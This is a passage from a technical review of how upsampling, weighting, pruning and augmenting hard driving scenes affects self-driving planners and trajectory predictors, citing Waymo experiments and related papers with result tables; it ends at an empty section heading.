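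Bronstein and colleagues adapted the idea to their ten buckets. Every 1,000 steps, they averaged the planner's recent loss in each bucket and set the bucket's sampling probability in proportion to exp(γ × average loss). They also reserved a little probability for buckets that had not been sampled recently. With γ = 0.1, the mix stayed close to uniform, but with γ = 1, at least 75% of the examples soon came from the hardest bucket. At 75%, full correction gives a scene from that bucket a weight of 0.13 and a scene from the others 3.6 on average, so a few easy scenes account for most of the loss. In Waymo's driving tests, full correction at this setting led to more collisions than no correction.

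Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, has a different goal. It minimises the average loss under the worst mix in some permitted set, not under any one mix. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups and allowed any mixture of them, in which case the worst mix is simply the group with the highest average loss. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats these steps:

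1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update the model with the example's gradient, multiplied by the group's weight.

In the braking example, DRO gives c = 5, where the ordinary and hard scenes have equal errors. The natural frequency of hard scenes does not affect this result. A developer could also get c = 5 by upsampling hard scenes to 50%. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such an equivalent mix exists whenever the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so an equivalent fixed mix may not exist for them.

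DRO's focus on the worst group is a drawback if that group is hard because its tracks are faulty or because no planner could have avoided the crash. The group's loss stays high however long training lasts, so it keeps its large weight at the expense of groups that the model could still improve on. A group's loss can also be high early on only because the model has not trained for long, so *STaR-DRO* (2026), a paper on language models, recommends starting with ordinary training.

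### Why the effect of weights can fade

A network large enough to fit every training example doesn't have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested how weighting affects such networks. They trained networks to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks then agreed on the label of a test image, similar to the 78% that agreed when only the random starting point differed.

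The explanation comes from earlier theory about linear networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its outputs more extreme. The examples closest to the boundary between the classes then dominate the loss, and the boundary settles where the gap between the classes is widest. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of this fading in the weights' effect.

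By the same reasoning, the effect of drawing a recording many times should fade, like the effect of giving it a large weight. Removing examples, however, changes where the data lie, and when Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the model's predictions changed and stayed changed. Collecting new hard scenes could therefore have a more lasting effect than repeating old ones.

Weights keep some of their effect if something stops the network from fitting the data so completely. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on the same image collection and reached the same conclusion about both.

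Sagawa and colleagues ran into the same problem with DRO on datasets with rare groups, such as a set of 4,795 bird pictures in which only 56 showed waterbirds on land. On another dataset, of celebrity faces, networks with standard settings classified the training pictures almost perfectly but reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in the test set, with or without DRO. With a much stronger L2 penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training.

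They also compared DRO with upsampling that drew every group equally often, after tuning each method. On the bird task, accuracy on the worst group was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with upsampling and 91.4% with DRO, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.1% with upsampling and 93.5% with DRO. On a language task, upsampling lowered accuracy on the worst group from 66.4% to 64.8% because it overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others, while DRO raised it to 77.7%.

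Weights can help a network learn rare classes sooner, even when their effect later fades. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Ordinary training separated the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, the network had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, training ends at the same solution with or without weights, and the weights only speed up learning of the rare classes. The choice of weights continues to matter in a case covered by *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), where developers retrain only a network's last layer on data that this layer cannot separate perfectly.

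All these experiments involve classification, mostly on small datasets. A dataset of hundreds of millions of driving examples contains many near-identical histories with different futures. A predictor trained on it is unlikely to fit them all exactly, so the weights probably keep their influence. The weights' effect is more likely to fade when a developer trains a large model for many passes over a small collection of hard scenes.

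### Keeping only the hard examples

Pruning is the most extreme change to the training mix, because it gives some examples a sampling probability of zero. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed pruning for a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Easy examples, which lie far from the boundary, show roughly where it is, while hard examples, which lie close to it, fix its exact position. It is therefore better to keep the hard examples when data are abundant and the easy ones when data are scarce. An image-recognition network showed the same reversal.

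The benefit depends on an accurate score. If the score's boundary is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, about 1.2 million labelled photographs, Sorscher and colleagues found that they could discard about 20% of the images using the best scores with little loss of accuracy. Every score they tested also worsened the imbalance between classes, so they had to rebalance the classes separately. A driving score could similarly fill the training set with busy junctions and leave out most other kinds of danger.

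*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), however, finds that most score-based pruning methods do worse than random selection when they keep about 30% of the data or less.

In the theory that Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) present in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, keeping the hard examples is best only if data are plentiful and the labels also come from a reliable source. They tested this on ImageNet with labels from another network. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that network had been trained on 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million.

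Dohmatob and colleagues apply the same idea to language models that solve competition mathematics problems. Training on 1,000 selected problems gave a higher average score than training on 114,000 (56.7% against 50.2%). But on the hardest questions, 1,000 examples gave 28.4% and a million gave 64.9%. They suggest that a few hard examples are enough to refine skills a model already has, but that learning new ones takes far more data. If the same is true of driving, a small set of dangerous scenes would help most with situations the planner can almost handle already.

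The strongest case for training on hard examples so far is a proof in *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026). It assumes a linear classifier with N input features, far more than N training examples, perfect labels and a perfect difficulty score. The best strategy is then to keep only about 2N examples, from a thin band very close to the boundary between the classes but not right on it. For 40 features and 40,000 examples, the formulas give an error rate of about 0.8% with all the data and 0.02% with the best 80 examples. When there are far fewer examples than features, it is best to keep the easiest 54%, or all of them if the difficulty score is poor.

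The same paper reaches the opposite conclusion for regression, where a model predicts a quantity rather than a category. Using all the data is best if the training and test labels follow the same rule, apart from random noise. Predicting where a car will be in 3 seconds is regression, while predicting whether it will give way is closer to classification. The argument for discarding ordinary scenes may therefore hold for only some of a driving model's tasks.

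## What happened when Waymo trained planners on difficult driving

Bronstein and colleagues tested at Waymo whether a planner trained mainly on hard scenes drives better overall. They trained otherwise identical planners on different mixes of the same driving logs and then had them drive in simulation.

### The experiment

The team cut more than 14,000 hours of driving logs into over 5 million ten-second segments and sorted them into ten equal buckets by Waymo's learned difficulty score. The planner learned partly by copying recorded actions and partly by adversarial imitation, in which it drives in simulation while a second network learns to distinguish its driving from the recordings. The planner learns to make the two indistinguishable. This gives it practice in handling its own mistakes, but the training does not directly penalise collisions. Each planner had a route to follow, and in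 the main tests all other road users replayed their recorded movements.

The team trained each main variant ten times from different random starting points, for 200,000 steps per run. They kept the version from each run that had the fewest collisions and road departures on a separate validation set. Each selected version then drove 16 times through each of 20,000 test segments, a random sample of driving from a different period.

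In the table, the collision rate is the percentage of segments in which the ego vehicle's outline overlapped another road user's, whoever was at fault. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road or the route. Route progress compares the distance the planner covered along the route with the distance the original driver covered.

| Training data | Collisions | Left the road | Left the route | Any failure | Route progress |
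|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 0.73% | 1.38% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 0.67% | 1.34% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 0.98% | 1.14% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 0.74% | 1.33% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Fixed mix favouring hard segments | 1.17% | 0.75% | 1.35% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual schedule | 1.25% | 0.74% | 1.19% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
| Hardest and easiest tenths together | 1.28% | 0.65% | 1.18% | 2.94% | 80.0% |
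| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 0.99% | 1.53% | 3.66% | 79.4% |

The planner trained on the easiest tenth collided almost three times as often as the one trained on a random tenth. It had seen very little traffic that it needed to respond to. The gradual schedule, which starts with an even mix and shifts towards hard segments, reduced the number of test segments with a collision by a sixth compared with the random tenth, from 300 to about 250 in 20,000.

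The standard errors of those two collision rates are 0.04 and 0.09 percentage points, so a difference of 0.25 is probably real. The schedule's improvement in overall failures, 0.36 points (standard errors 0.11 and 0.13), is less certain. For the hardest tenth alone, the overall improvement of 0.18 points could easily be due to chance.

None of these planners was close to being roadworthy. A collision in 1.25% of ten-second segments is about one every 13 minutes of simulated driving. The experiment shows how the training mix affects a fairly weak planner, and a planner that crashes thousands of times less often may respond differently.

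### What the hard-only planners lost

The overall figures combine gains on hard segments with losses on easy ones. The planner trained only on hard segments and the one trained on the fixed mix collided much less often than the random-tenth planner on the hardest tenth of the test segments and on a separate set from the hardest 1%. On the easiest tenth and on segments of fairly low difficulty, they did no better, and sometimes worse, and were especially prone to leaving the road or the route. Bronstein and colleagues attribute this to easy segments being too rare in training.

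A planner trained only in busy traffic may come to depend on other vehicles as a guide, and then struggle to follow the lane or take the right exit on an empty road. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found signs of this dependence in planners trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. When they removed surrounding vehicles at random, the planners drove worse, although an emptier road should be easier. Neither team tested whether training only on difficult driving makes the dependence stronger.

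Adding the easiest tenth back fixed most of these problems. The planner trained on both ends of the scale left the road and the route less often than the hard-only planner, and its collision rate hardly rose. The easiest tenth provided practice that the hard data lacked, since the planner trained on it alone had the lowest rate of route failures in the table. The combined set was twice as large as the others, but size is unlikely to explain the improvement, because ten times as much random data had made no difference. Leaving out the middle eight buckets apparently did no harm. The planner seems to have needed some practice on easy driving, but not training data that exactly matched the natural distribution.

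The planner trained on only the hardest 1% of segments, roughly 50,000, collided slightly less often than the one trained on the natural mix. But it left the route more often than any other planner in the table, and it left the road about as often as the planner trained on the easiest tenth and more often than the rest. The difficulty score predicts only collisions and near misses, so the hardest 1% may not contain much that teaches a planner to follow a route. This planner also had a tenth as many segments as most of the others, so the result doesn't separate the effect of narrow data from the effect of having less data.

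### What happened when the team corrected for upsampling

In an appendix, Bronstein and colleagues tested loss-driven sampling, which favours whichever buckets currently give the planner the highest loss. They combined mild and strong versions with different amounts of correction by importance weights. The collision rates on the natural test set were:

| Sampling | No correction | Partial correction (β = 0.5) | Full correction (β = 1) |
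|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.32% | 1.39% | 1.63% |
| Strong | 1.06% | 1.47% | 1.99% |

Strong sampling without correction had the lowest collision rate of any variant, at 1.06%. With full correction, strong sampling should in theory produce the same planner as the natural mix, with a collision rate near 1.50%, but the actual rate was a third higher. A likely reason is that the large weights on a few easy segments made training unstable.

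A planner can do better on the natural distribution when its training upsamples hard segments, because the training loss measures how closely the planner resembles the recorded driver, while the test counts crashes. Averaged over natural driving, the loss mostly reflects how well the planner matches the driver on quiet roads, where a small mismatch does no harm. Upsampling hard segments puts more weight on the places where a mismatch is likely to cause a crash. Importance weights undo this by restoring the natural average, which is a poor substitute for safety.

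One result appears to contradict this. A variant that used distributionally robust optimisation with mild sampling and full correction had the lowest overall failure rate, 2.83%, and a collision rate of 1.16%. However, the robust method adds its own weights, which move the training objective away from the natural average again, and a parameter between 0 and 1 controls how far they can move it. This variant set the parameter to 0.05. The collision rate was 1.49% at 0.25 and 1.65% at 1. With strong sampling and the parameter at 1, the collision rate reached 2.33% and the overall failure rate 5.14%. A developer would have to find the right setting by trial.

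### Adding a reward for staying clear of danger

*Imitation Is Not Enough* used the same difficulty score to test whether a reward would help a planner learn from hard driving. Its data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The full training set had 6.4 million ten-second segments. The hardest 10% of a separate collection supplied 400,000 segments, and the hardest 1% supplied 40,000.

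The paper compares four ways of training: direct imitation of recorded actions, adversarial imitation, reinforcement learning from a reward alone, and direct imitation combined with a reward. The table gives the percentage of segments in which the vehicle collided or left the road, averaged over three training runs. Leaving the route does not count as a failure here, so the rates are not comparable with the overall failure rates of Bronstein and colleagues.

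| Method | Hardest 1% test, trained on all data | Hardest 1% test, trained on hardest tenth | Hardest 1% test, trained on hardest 1% | Natural test, trained on all data | Natural test, trained on hardest tenth | Natural test, trained on hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 9.74% | 5.79% | 7.66% | 4.35% | 3.64% | 6.85% |
| Adversarial imitation | 7.28% | 4.21% | 4.24% | 2.48% | 2.45% | 3.79% |
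| Reward only | 5.29% | 4.33% | 4.15% | 6.66% | 5.60% | 5.98% |
| Imitation plus reward | 3.72% | 2.59% | 3.61% | 3.35% | 2.81% | 3.38% |

The paper concludes that all the methods perform best when trained on the hardest tenth. The results in the table agree, except that the reward-only planner did slightly better on the hardest test after training on the hardest 1%. Training on the hardest tenth helped adversarial imitation only on hard scenes, since its failure rate on the natural test barely changed.

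Direct imitation suffered most from a small training set. It failed more often when trained on the hardest 1% than on the hardest 10%, even when tested only on the hardest 1%. The planner trained with both imitation and reward also did best with the hardest 10%, but it performed as well with only 40,000 training segments as with 6.4 million.

The reward has a simple form. Its collision part is:

collision reward = min(d − 1, 0)

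Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. The penalty is zero at a metre or more, 0.7 at 30 centimetres and 1 at contact. A similar term discourages driving close to the edge of the road. Because the penalty begins before contact, the planner learns from near misses as well as crashes. This graded reward led to fewer failures than one that penalised only failures.

Each recording gives imitation only one example of correct driving, so a planner trained on few recordings has little to guide it once it drifts off their paths. The imitation loss is also the same for a 30-centimetre error beside an empty lane as for one beside a parked car. A reward applies wherever the planner ends up, so the planner can try many speeds and positions in one recorded scene and learn which are dangerous. A sample of 40 failures by each planner is consistent with this explanation, with 16 glancing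 collisions with something alongside for adversarial imitation and 8 for imitation plus reward.

The reward could not replace imitation, however. The reward-only planner swerved and accelerated abruptly, and covered 71% to 78% of the original driver's distance. Outside Waymo, Jeon and colleagues had better results with reinforcement learning. Their planner, trained on at most 10,000 scenes, collided much less often than an imitation planner and still covered 99% of the distance to its goal.

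The paper's headline result is that a planner trained with imitation plus reward failed 38% less often than one trained with adversarial imitation on the hardest 1% of segments (2.59% against 4.21%). On the natural test, the imitation-plus-reward planner failed more often (2.81% against 2.45%), although the difference is within the variation between runs. The same planner failed on only 1.76% of segments in a test drawn from the hardest half. For its natural rate to be 2.81%, it would have had to fail on about 3.9% of the easier half, more than on the hardest 1%. That estimate is rough because the test sets came from different collections, but it suggests that the planner had problems in easy driving that the 38% figure does not measure.

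Training on harder driving may have made this planner more hesitant. Its route progress fell from 95% to 88% and then 75% as the training data became harder, although the last figure varied widely between runs. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost progress without greatly harming safety, but a large reward made the planner less safe.

### Replayed traffic and a difficulty score from related planners

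A hesitant planner does especially badly when other traffic only replays its recorded movements, because a car behind may drive into it. Such collisions made up 15 of the 40 sampled failures for imitation plus reward and 6 of the 40 for adversarial imitation. Some of those cars would have stopped in real traffic, so replay probably made imitation plus reward look worse than it was.

Bronstein and colleagues checked their result by replacing some of the replayed vehicles with simulated drivers that could react. The planner trained on the fixed mix still collided less often than the random-tenth planner (1.16% against 1.47%), but it covered only 75.5% of the original driver's distance, compared with 84.6%. Its collision rate was 21% lower before adjusting for distance and about 12% lower after. The test also required at least eight vehicles that the simulation could control, so under 1% of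 the segments came from the easiest bucket and about 26% from the hardest. With so few easy segments, the test provides little evidence about the losses on quiet roads.

The difficulty score is another possible weakness, because the team trained it on failures of other Waymo planners. It also worked for a planner of a substantially different design, but all these planners came from Waymo and learned from its logs. The random test set rules out the simplest kind of overfitting, in which a planner improves only on segments that the score selects. The test set doesn't show whether the planner would better handle a danger that doesn't appear in Waymo's logs.

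Difficulty may not be the best basis for choosing a planner's training scenes. *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026) compares three ways of weighting scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset of about 1,300 hours of driving. The weights are based on features that indicate a scene's difficulty, on the model's training loss, or on gradient similarity, which estimates whether learning from one scene would also reduce the error on others. Gradient similarity was the most effective and stable of the three, and it ranked scenes very differently from the difficulty features.

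The Waymo experiment compared 23 variants, including three baselines, so the best result probably owes something to luck. Mild loss-driven sampling kept the mix close to uniform, leaving little to correct, yet collision rates ranged from 1.32% to 1.63% depending on the correction. That spread is larger than the gain from the gradual schedule. The pattern across all the variants is more convincing than any single figure. All nine variants that favoured hard segments without correction had fewer collisions than both planners trained on the natural mix, and seven of the eight with full correction had more than the planner trained on all the data.

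### Whether a tenth of the data was enough

Bronstein and colleagues inferred from their two planners trained on the natural mix of driving that adding more common scenes brings rapidly diminishing returns. But both planners trained for the same number of steps, so the one with all the data trained on more varied scenes but not for longer. The planners also shared the same design, and a larger network might have made better use of the extra recordings.

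Other closed-loop tests have also found a plateau, but at very different amounts of data. Jeon and colleagues' imitation planner improved little after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. Naumann and colleagues found the plateau at 256 hours. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained on up to 4 million recordings, about 30,000 hours, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Safety scores in their simulations rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings, or roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. Because the limit varies a hundredfold, it probably depends more on the planner and the test than on how much useful information the logs contain.

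Open-loop error has been slower to level off. Zheng and colleagues found that average displacement error was proportional to the number of recordings raised to the power −0.188, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12%. In *Generalizing Motion Planners with Mixture of Experts for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that error on held-out Li Auto data kept falling up to a billion training samples. They didn't test in simulation whether the planners trained on that dataset also drove more safely.

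In later work at Waymo on a much larger scale, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, drawing on 447,000 hours of driving. Scenario failures in closed-loop simulation kept falling as they used more computing power. In *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo presents this as confirmation that more data and computing power can improve self-driving vehicles.

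The result doesn't directly contradict the 2022 finding, because model size and data grew together. For every tenfold increase in computing power, the best results came from a model about four times larger, trained on nearly three times as many examples. The team had also filtered the later dataset for interesting and varied driving, and had chosen the closed-loop test scenarios in the same way.

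A planner's design also affects how much it benefits from more data. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs in the CARLA driving simulator. One outputs a single path, so if some drivers in the data passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it tends to average the two and steer into the obstacle. The other, a diffusion planner, starts from random noise and refines it into one of the plausible paths. The diffusion planner benefited more from additional data. The training routes already over-represented rare scenarios, so the comparison does not show that ordinary driving alone would have been enough.

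Making a planner larger can improve its performance on hard scenes without upsampling. Sun and colleagues trained planners of 100 million and 800 million parameters on nuPlan after removing the filters that earlier work had used to select scenario types. With reactive traffic, the larger planner scored 82.0 out of 100 on a set of hard cases, compared with 78.4 for the smaller one. On artificial scenarios unlike the training data, such as a crash site blocking the road, the larger planner scored 46.0 and the smaller one 42.1. Increasing a planner's size may therefore provide some of the benefit that a small planner gets from upsampling.

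Adding recordings of scenes a planner handles badly can still be far more efficient than adding recordings of every kind. Zheng and colleagues picked two kinds of scene involving side roads that their planner handled badly and added new recordings of them, rather than repeating existing ones, while keeping the total at 2 million. For one kind, going from 4,972 recordings to 21,836 reduced the average error from 0.79 to 0.53 metres. If that kind followed the same general trend as the whole dataset, the same improvement would take over 14 million extra recordings of untargeted data. For the other, going from 643 to 2,569 reduced the error from 0.79 to 0.59 metres. The published comparison covers only open-loop error on the two targeted kinds, so it is unknown whether the planner got worse in other ways.

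Broad data can also help with kinds of scenes missing from training. Zheng and colleagues left out two kinds, steering around obstacles at highway speed and waiting in a queue to turn. A planner trained on 50,000 recordings of other driving had clearly larger errors on these scenes than on similar scenes it had trained on. The gap narrowed rapidly as the data grew to 2 million recordings, and it disappeared on the highway scenes. The training data included highway driving and low-speed steering around obstacles, so the planner had to combine familiar skills, which is easier than responding to an entirely new danger.

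Scaling helped less in the moments just before a crash. Jeon and colleagues applied simple classifiers to a planner's internal signals to infer where it predicted nearby vehicles would go. With more data, planners became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still recognized the critical vehicle too late. Correcting the mistaken prediction inside the network made the planned path safer, which suggests that late recognition was part of the problem. Training on more of these moments might help, but Baniodeh and colleagues leave open whether sampling harder scenarios would let large models learn more from less data.

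## Training predictors to handle rare movements

A planner that overestimates danger drives more cautiously than it needs to, which may be acceptable if it leads to fewer crashes. Such a bias is less acceptable in a predictor, because its task is to forecast what other people will do. It has to account for the rare car that swerves without predicting that every car will. Returning several paths helps because one of them can be an unlikely swerve, but the predictor still has to find that path and give it a sensible probability.

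Upsampling also affects planners and predictors differently. Waymo's planners probably improved when trained on a harder mix of scenarios because their training loss measured resemblance to a human driver, while the test counted crashes. A predictor's training loss and its usual test both mainly measure distance from the recorded path, so giving rare movements extra weight tends to make the average forecast worse.

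Several comparisons show that emphasizing certain cases in training can increase the overall error. Rao and colleagues cite results for a variant of the predictor Trajectron++ on ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings. Resampling reduced its final displacement error, which as usual counts only the closest of the predicted paths, from 2.54 to 2.17 metres on the hardest 1% of cases, but raised it from 0.32 to 0.47 metres on all cases. When Yang and colleagues gave crowded scenes more weight in training, the final error of the predictor HiVT on the Argoverse 1 dataset rose from 1.04 to 1.11 metres. Duplicating the crowded scenes had the same effect. Newer methods try to improve forecasts of rare movements without making forecasts of common ones worse.

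### Grouping similar movements

A predictor turns a road user's movement and surroundings into an embedding, then turns the embedding into future paths. If the embeddings of rare movements are scattered among those of common ones, the predictor tends to give both the same forecast. Contrastive learning adds a loss that pulls some pairs of embeddings together and pushes others apart, so that rare movements form groups of their own.

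Makansi and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to pull together the embeddings of difficult examples. FEND, a method from 2023, sorted trajectories into clusters, and TrACT, from 2024, identified the difficult ones by how training progressed on them. AMD, the 2025 method of Rao and colleagues, combines several of these ideas:

1. Make an altered copy of a road user's recorded history by removing redundant points, shifting the whole path, deleting random points or keeping only one stretch of it.
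2. Pull the embeddings of the original and the copy together.
3. Push the original away from the other trajectories whose embeddings are most similar to it.
4. At intervals, sort all the embeddings into clusters, which serve as provisional labels for kinds of movement.
5. Pull each trajectory towards the others in its cluster and push it away from those in other clusters.

Steps 2 and 3 use this loss:

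contrastive loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + the sum over i of exp(s_i⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the original and its copy, s_i⁻ is the similarity between the original and another trajectory i, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1, s⁺ is 0.8 and there is one other trajectory. The loss is 0.31 if that trajectory's similarity to the original is 0.7, but only 0.002 if it is 0.2. Training therefore mainly separates trajectories that the network still confuses. Some of those may show the same rare movement, so step 3 pushes apart examples that belong together and step 5 must bring them back together. To stop large clusters from dominating, the weights in step 5 keep the total pull on a trajectory the same whether its cluster has ten members or ten thousand.

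*SAIL* follows the same outline but also uses scores for prediction error, collision risk and abrupt movement. During training, the predictor learns to estimate these scores from the scene, and a small network uses them to choose how to alter each trajectory. SAIL sorts the embeddings into only five clusters, too few to give each kind of rare event its own group. Five clusters worked best, with a final error of 1.58 metres on the hardest 1% of cases, compared with 1.95 for two clusters and 1.73 for seven.

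The table compares these methods' errors, in metres, on 2-second forecasts for nuScenes. The hardest scenes are those with the largest final prediction error. SAIL takes that error from Trajectron++. AMD and SAIL each use a network designed by their own team.

| Method | Final error, hardest 1% | Final error, hardest 5% | Final error, all data | Average error, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ variant | 4.43 | 2.41 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
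| The same with contrastive learning (2021) | 2.85 | 1.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| FEND (2023) | 2.50 | 1.31 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| TrACT (2024) | 2.65 | 1.49 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| AMD (2025) | 1.66 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SAIL (2026) | 1.58 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Part of this progress comes from better networks, not from special handling of rare movements. When Rao and colleagues removed all four of AMD's special components, the final error on the hardest 1% was 2.41 metres, already lower than FEND's. Adding the components reduced it by 31%, to 1.66 metres. But they also reduced the error on the easiest 95% by 30%, from 0.23 to 0.16 metres, so they seem to improve forecasting in general.

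*SAIL* reports a 28.8% lower error on the hardest 1% of cases than the best previous method, but that comparison omits AMD, a model from an overlapping team. SAIL's error on those cases is 5% lower than AMD's, and its final errors on the hardest 5% and on all data are slightly larger. The two papers also report identical 6-second errors for every type of manoeuvre, 12 figures in all. Two different models are very unlikely to produce the same figures, so these figures are best treated as one result.

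AMD's average error on all data is worse than FEND's and no smaller than AMD's own final error. This is unusual, because forecasts normally get less accurate further into the future. The reason may be that AMD's predicted paths spread out, so one of them often ends near the right spot even if it took a different route there.

### Simulating new versions of failed scenes

Contrastive learning changes how a predictor represents existing recordings. Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, instead create new examples from the scenes that the predictor gets wrong. Their method, GALTraj, trains a predictor in the ordinary way for two-thirds of the planned passes through the data, and then repeats this cycle:

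1. Find every road user whose average displacement error exceeds a fixed threshold, and mark the scene as part of the tail.
2. Simulate a new future for that scene.
3. Move the time window by a random amount, so that some of the simulated future becomes the history in the new example.
4. Add the new scenes to the training data, draw them more often than the older ones, and continue training.

The simulator in step 2 is a diffusion model, and it mostly produces common movements when it refines paths from pure noise. To keep a rare movement while changing the traffic around it, GALTraj starts the badly predicted road user from its recorded path with only a quarter of the usual noise steps applied, which preserves most of the movement. Road users that interact strongly with that one start from their recorded paths with 60% of the noise steps applied. All the others start from pure noise, and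 the simulator steers them away from collisions and keeps them on the road.

Park and colleagues tested GALTraj with an existing predictor, QCNet, on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They defined the hardest 1% by QCNet's errors before the special training. Only one forecast in a thousand has an error above the 99.9th percentile. Every method used the same number of examples in each training pass.

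| Training | Average error, hardest 1% (m) | Average error, 99.9th percentile (m) | Final error, all data (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.81 | 8.42 | 0.654 |
| Resampling tail scenes | 4.30 | 8.01 | 0.668 |
| Retraining only the output stage on balanced data | 4.45 | 8.42 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning (2021 method) | 4.12 | 6.71 | 0.613 |
| Simulation without guidance | 4.56 | 7.91 | 0.612 |
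| GALTraj | 3.43 | 6.05 | 0.558 |

GALTraj improved forecasts of both rare and common movements, while resampling the tail scenes slightly increased the overall error. Simulation without guidance improved forecasts overall but had little effect on the tail. With MTR, GALTraj also reduced the average error on the hardest 1% from 7.71 to 5.87 metres and the final error on all data from 0.806 to 0.773 metres. With QCNet on another dataset, Argoverse 2, it reduced the same errors from 4.47 to 3.76 metres and from 0.545 to 0.524 metres.

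The gains were much larger on scenes that the predictor had already seen. When Park and colleagues tested QCNet on its own training data, GALTraj reduced the error on the hardest 1% by 69%, from 7.38 to 2.29 metres, compared with 29% on new scenes. They take the 69% reduction as evidence that existing networks have enough capacity to represent rare movements.

The simulated scenes may also teach a predictor to expect rare movements too often, just as it would if only the cars that did cut in were upsampled. If one car in a hundred makes a U-turn at a junction and the predictor misses it, GALTraj adds new scenes in which that car still makes the U-turn, but none for the 99 cars that drove on. The errors in the table would not reveal this bias, because they ignore the probability the predictor assigns to each path.

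### Keeping the crowded scenes in a smaller dataset

Yang and colleagues tilt the mix by removing ordinary scenes. Their method, Den-TP, defines the tail by the number of road users in a scene, and selects a smaller training set in four steps:

1. Train a predictor briefly and use its gradients to describe each scene.
2. Sort the scenes into ranges by number of road users.
3. Start with the most crowded range and divide the remaining budget equally among the ranges still to be processed. Keep the whole range if it fits within its share.
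4. If it does not fit, choose scenes from it one at a time, favouring those that resemble many unselected scenes but few selected ones.

Suppose a dataset has 50 crowded scenes, 150 busy ones and 800 quiet ones, and the budget is 500 scenes. Split equally, the budget allows 166 scenes per range, so all 50 crowded scenes stay. The remaining 450 places allow 225 for each of the other two ranges, so all 150 busy scenes stay too. The last 300 places go to quiet scenes.

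When Den-TP halved Argoverse 1, the share of scenes with at least 40 road users doubled, from 14.8% to 29.7%. The method therefore kept practically all of these scenes and made its cuts among the quieter ones. The table gives the final error, in metres, that Yang and colleagues report for the predictor HPNet after training on different data.

| Training data | Fewer than 40 road users | 40 or more | 60 or more | 80 or more |
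|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 0.833 | 1.202 | 1.463 | 1.771 |
| Random half | 0.903 | 1.336 | 1.850 | 2.086 |
| Half chosen by Den-TP | 0.861 | 1.210 | 1.461 | 1.698 |

The Den-TP half was better than a random half at every level of crowding. Compared with the full dataset, it clearly reduced the error only in scenes with at least 80 road users, by 4%. The full dataset contained the same crowded scenes, so the gain presumably came from reducing the influence of quiet ones. Scenes that crowded are very rare, and across the whole test set HPNet's final error rose by 5%, from 0.871 to 0.913 metres.

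The choice of ordinary scenes mattered too. When HiVT was trained on half the dataset, with the crowded scenes kept and the rest chosen at random, the final error was 1.11 metres, compared with 1.07 for Den-TP and 1.04 for the full dataset. The main benefit of Den-TP is shorter training time, and using 60% of the data saved more than 100 of the 307 hours that HPNet needed. Much smaller sets worked badly, with a final error of 3.42 metres when only 1% of the data was used.

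Den-TP may also reduce predicted collisions. Yang and colleagues report a mean collision rate in crowded scenes of 0.125 after training on the selected half of the data, 0.148 after training on a random half, and 0.134 for what appears to be the full dataset. This rate probably counts overlaps between predicted paths, averaged over the possible futures.

### Retraining with SafeShift scores

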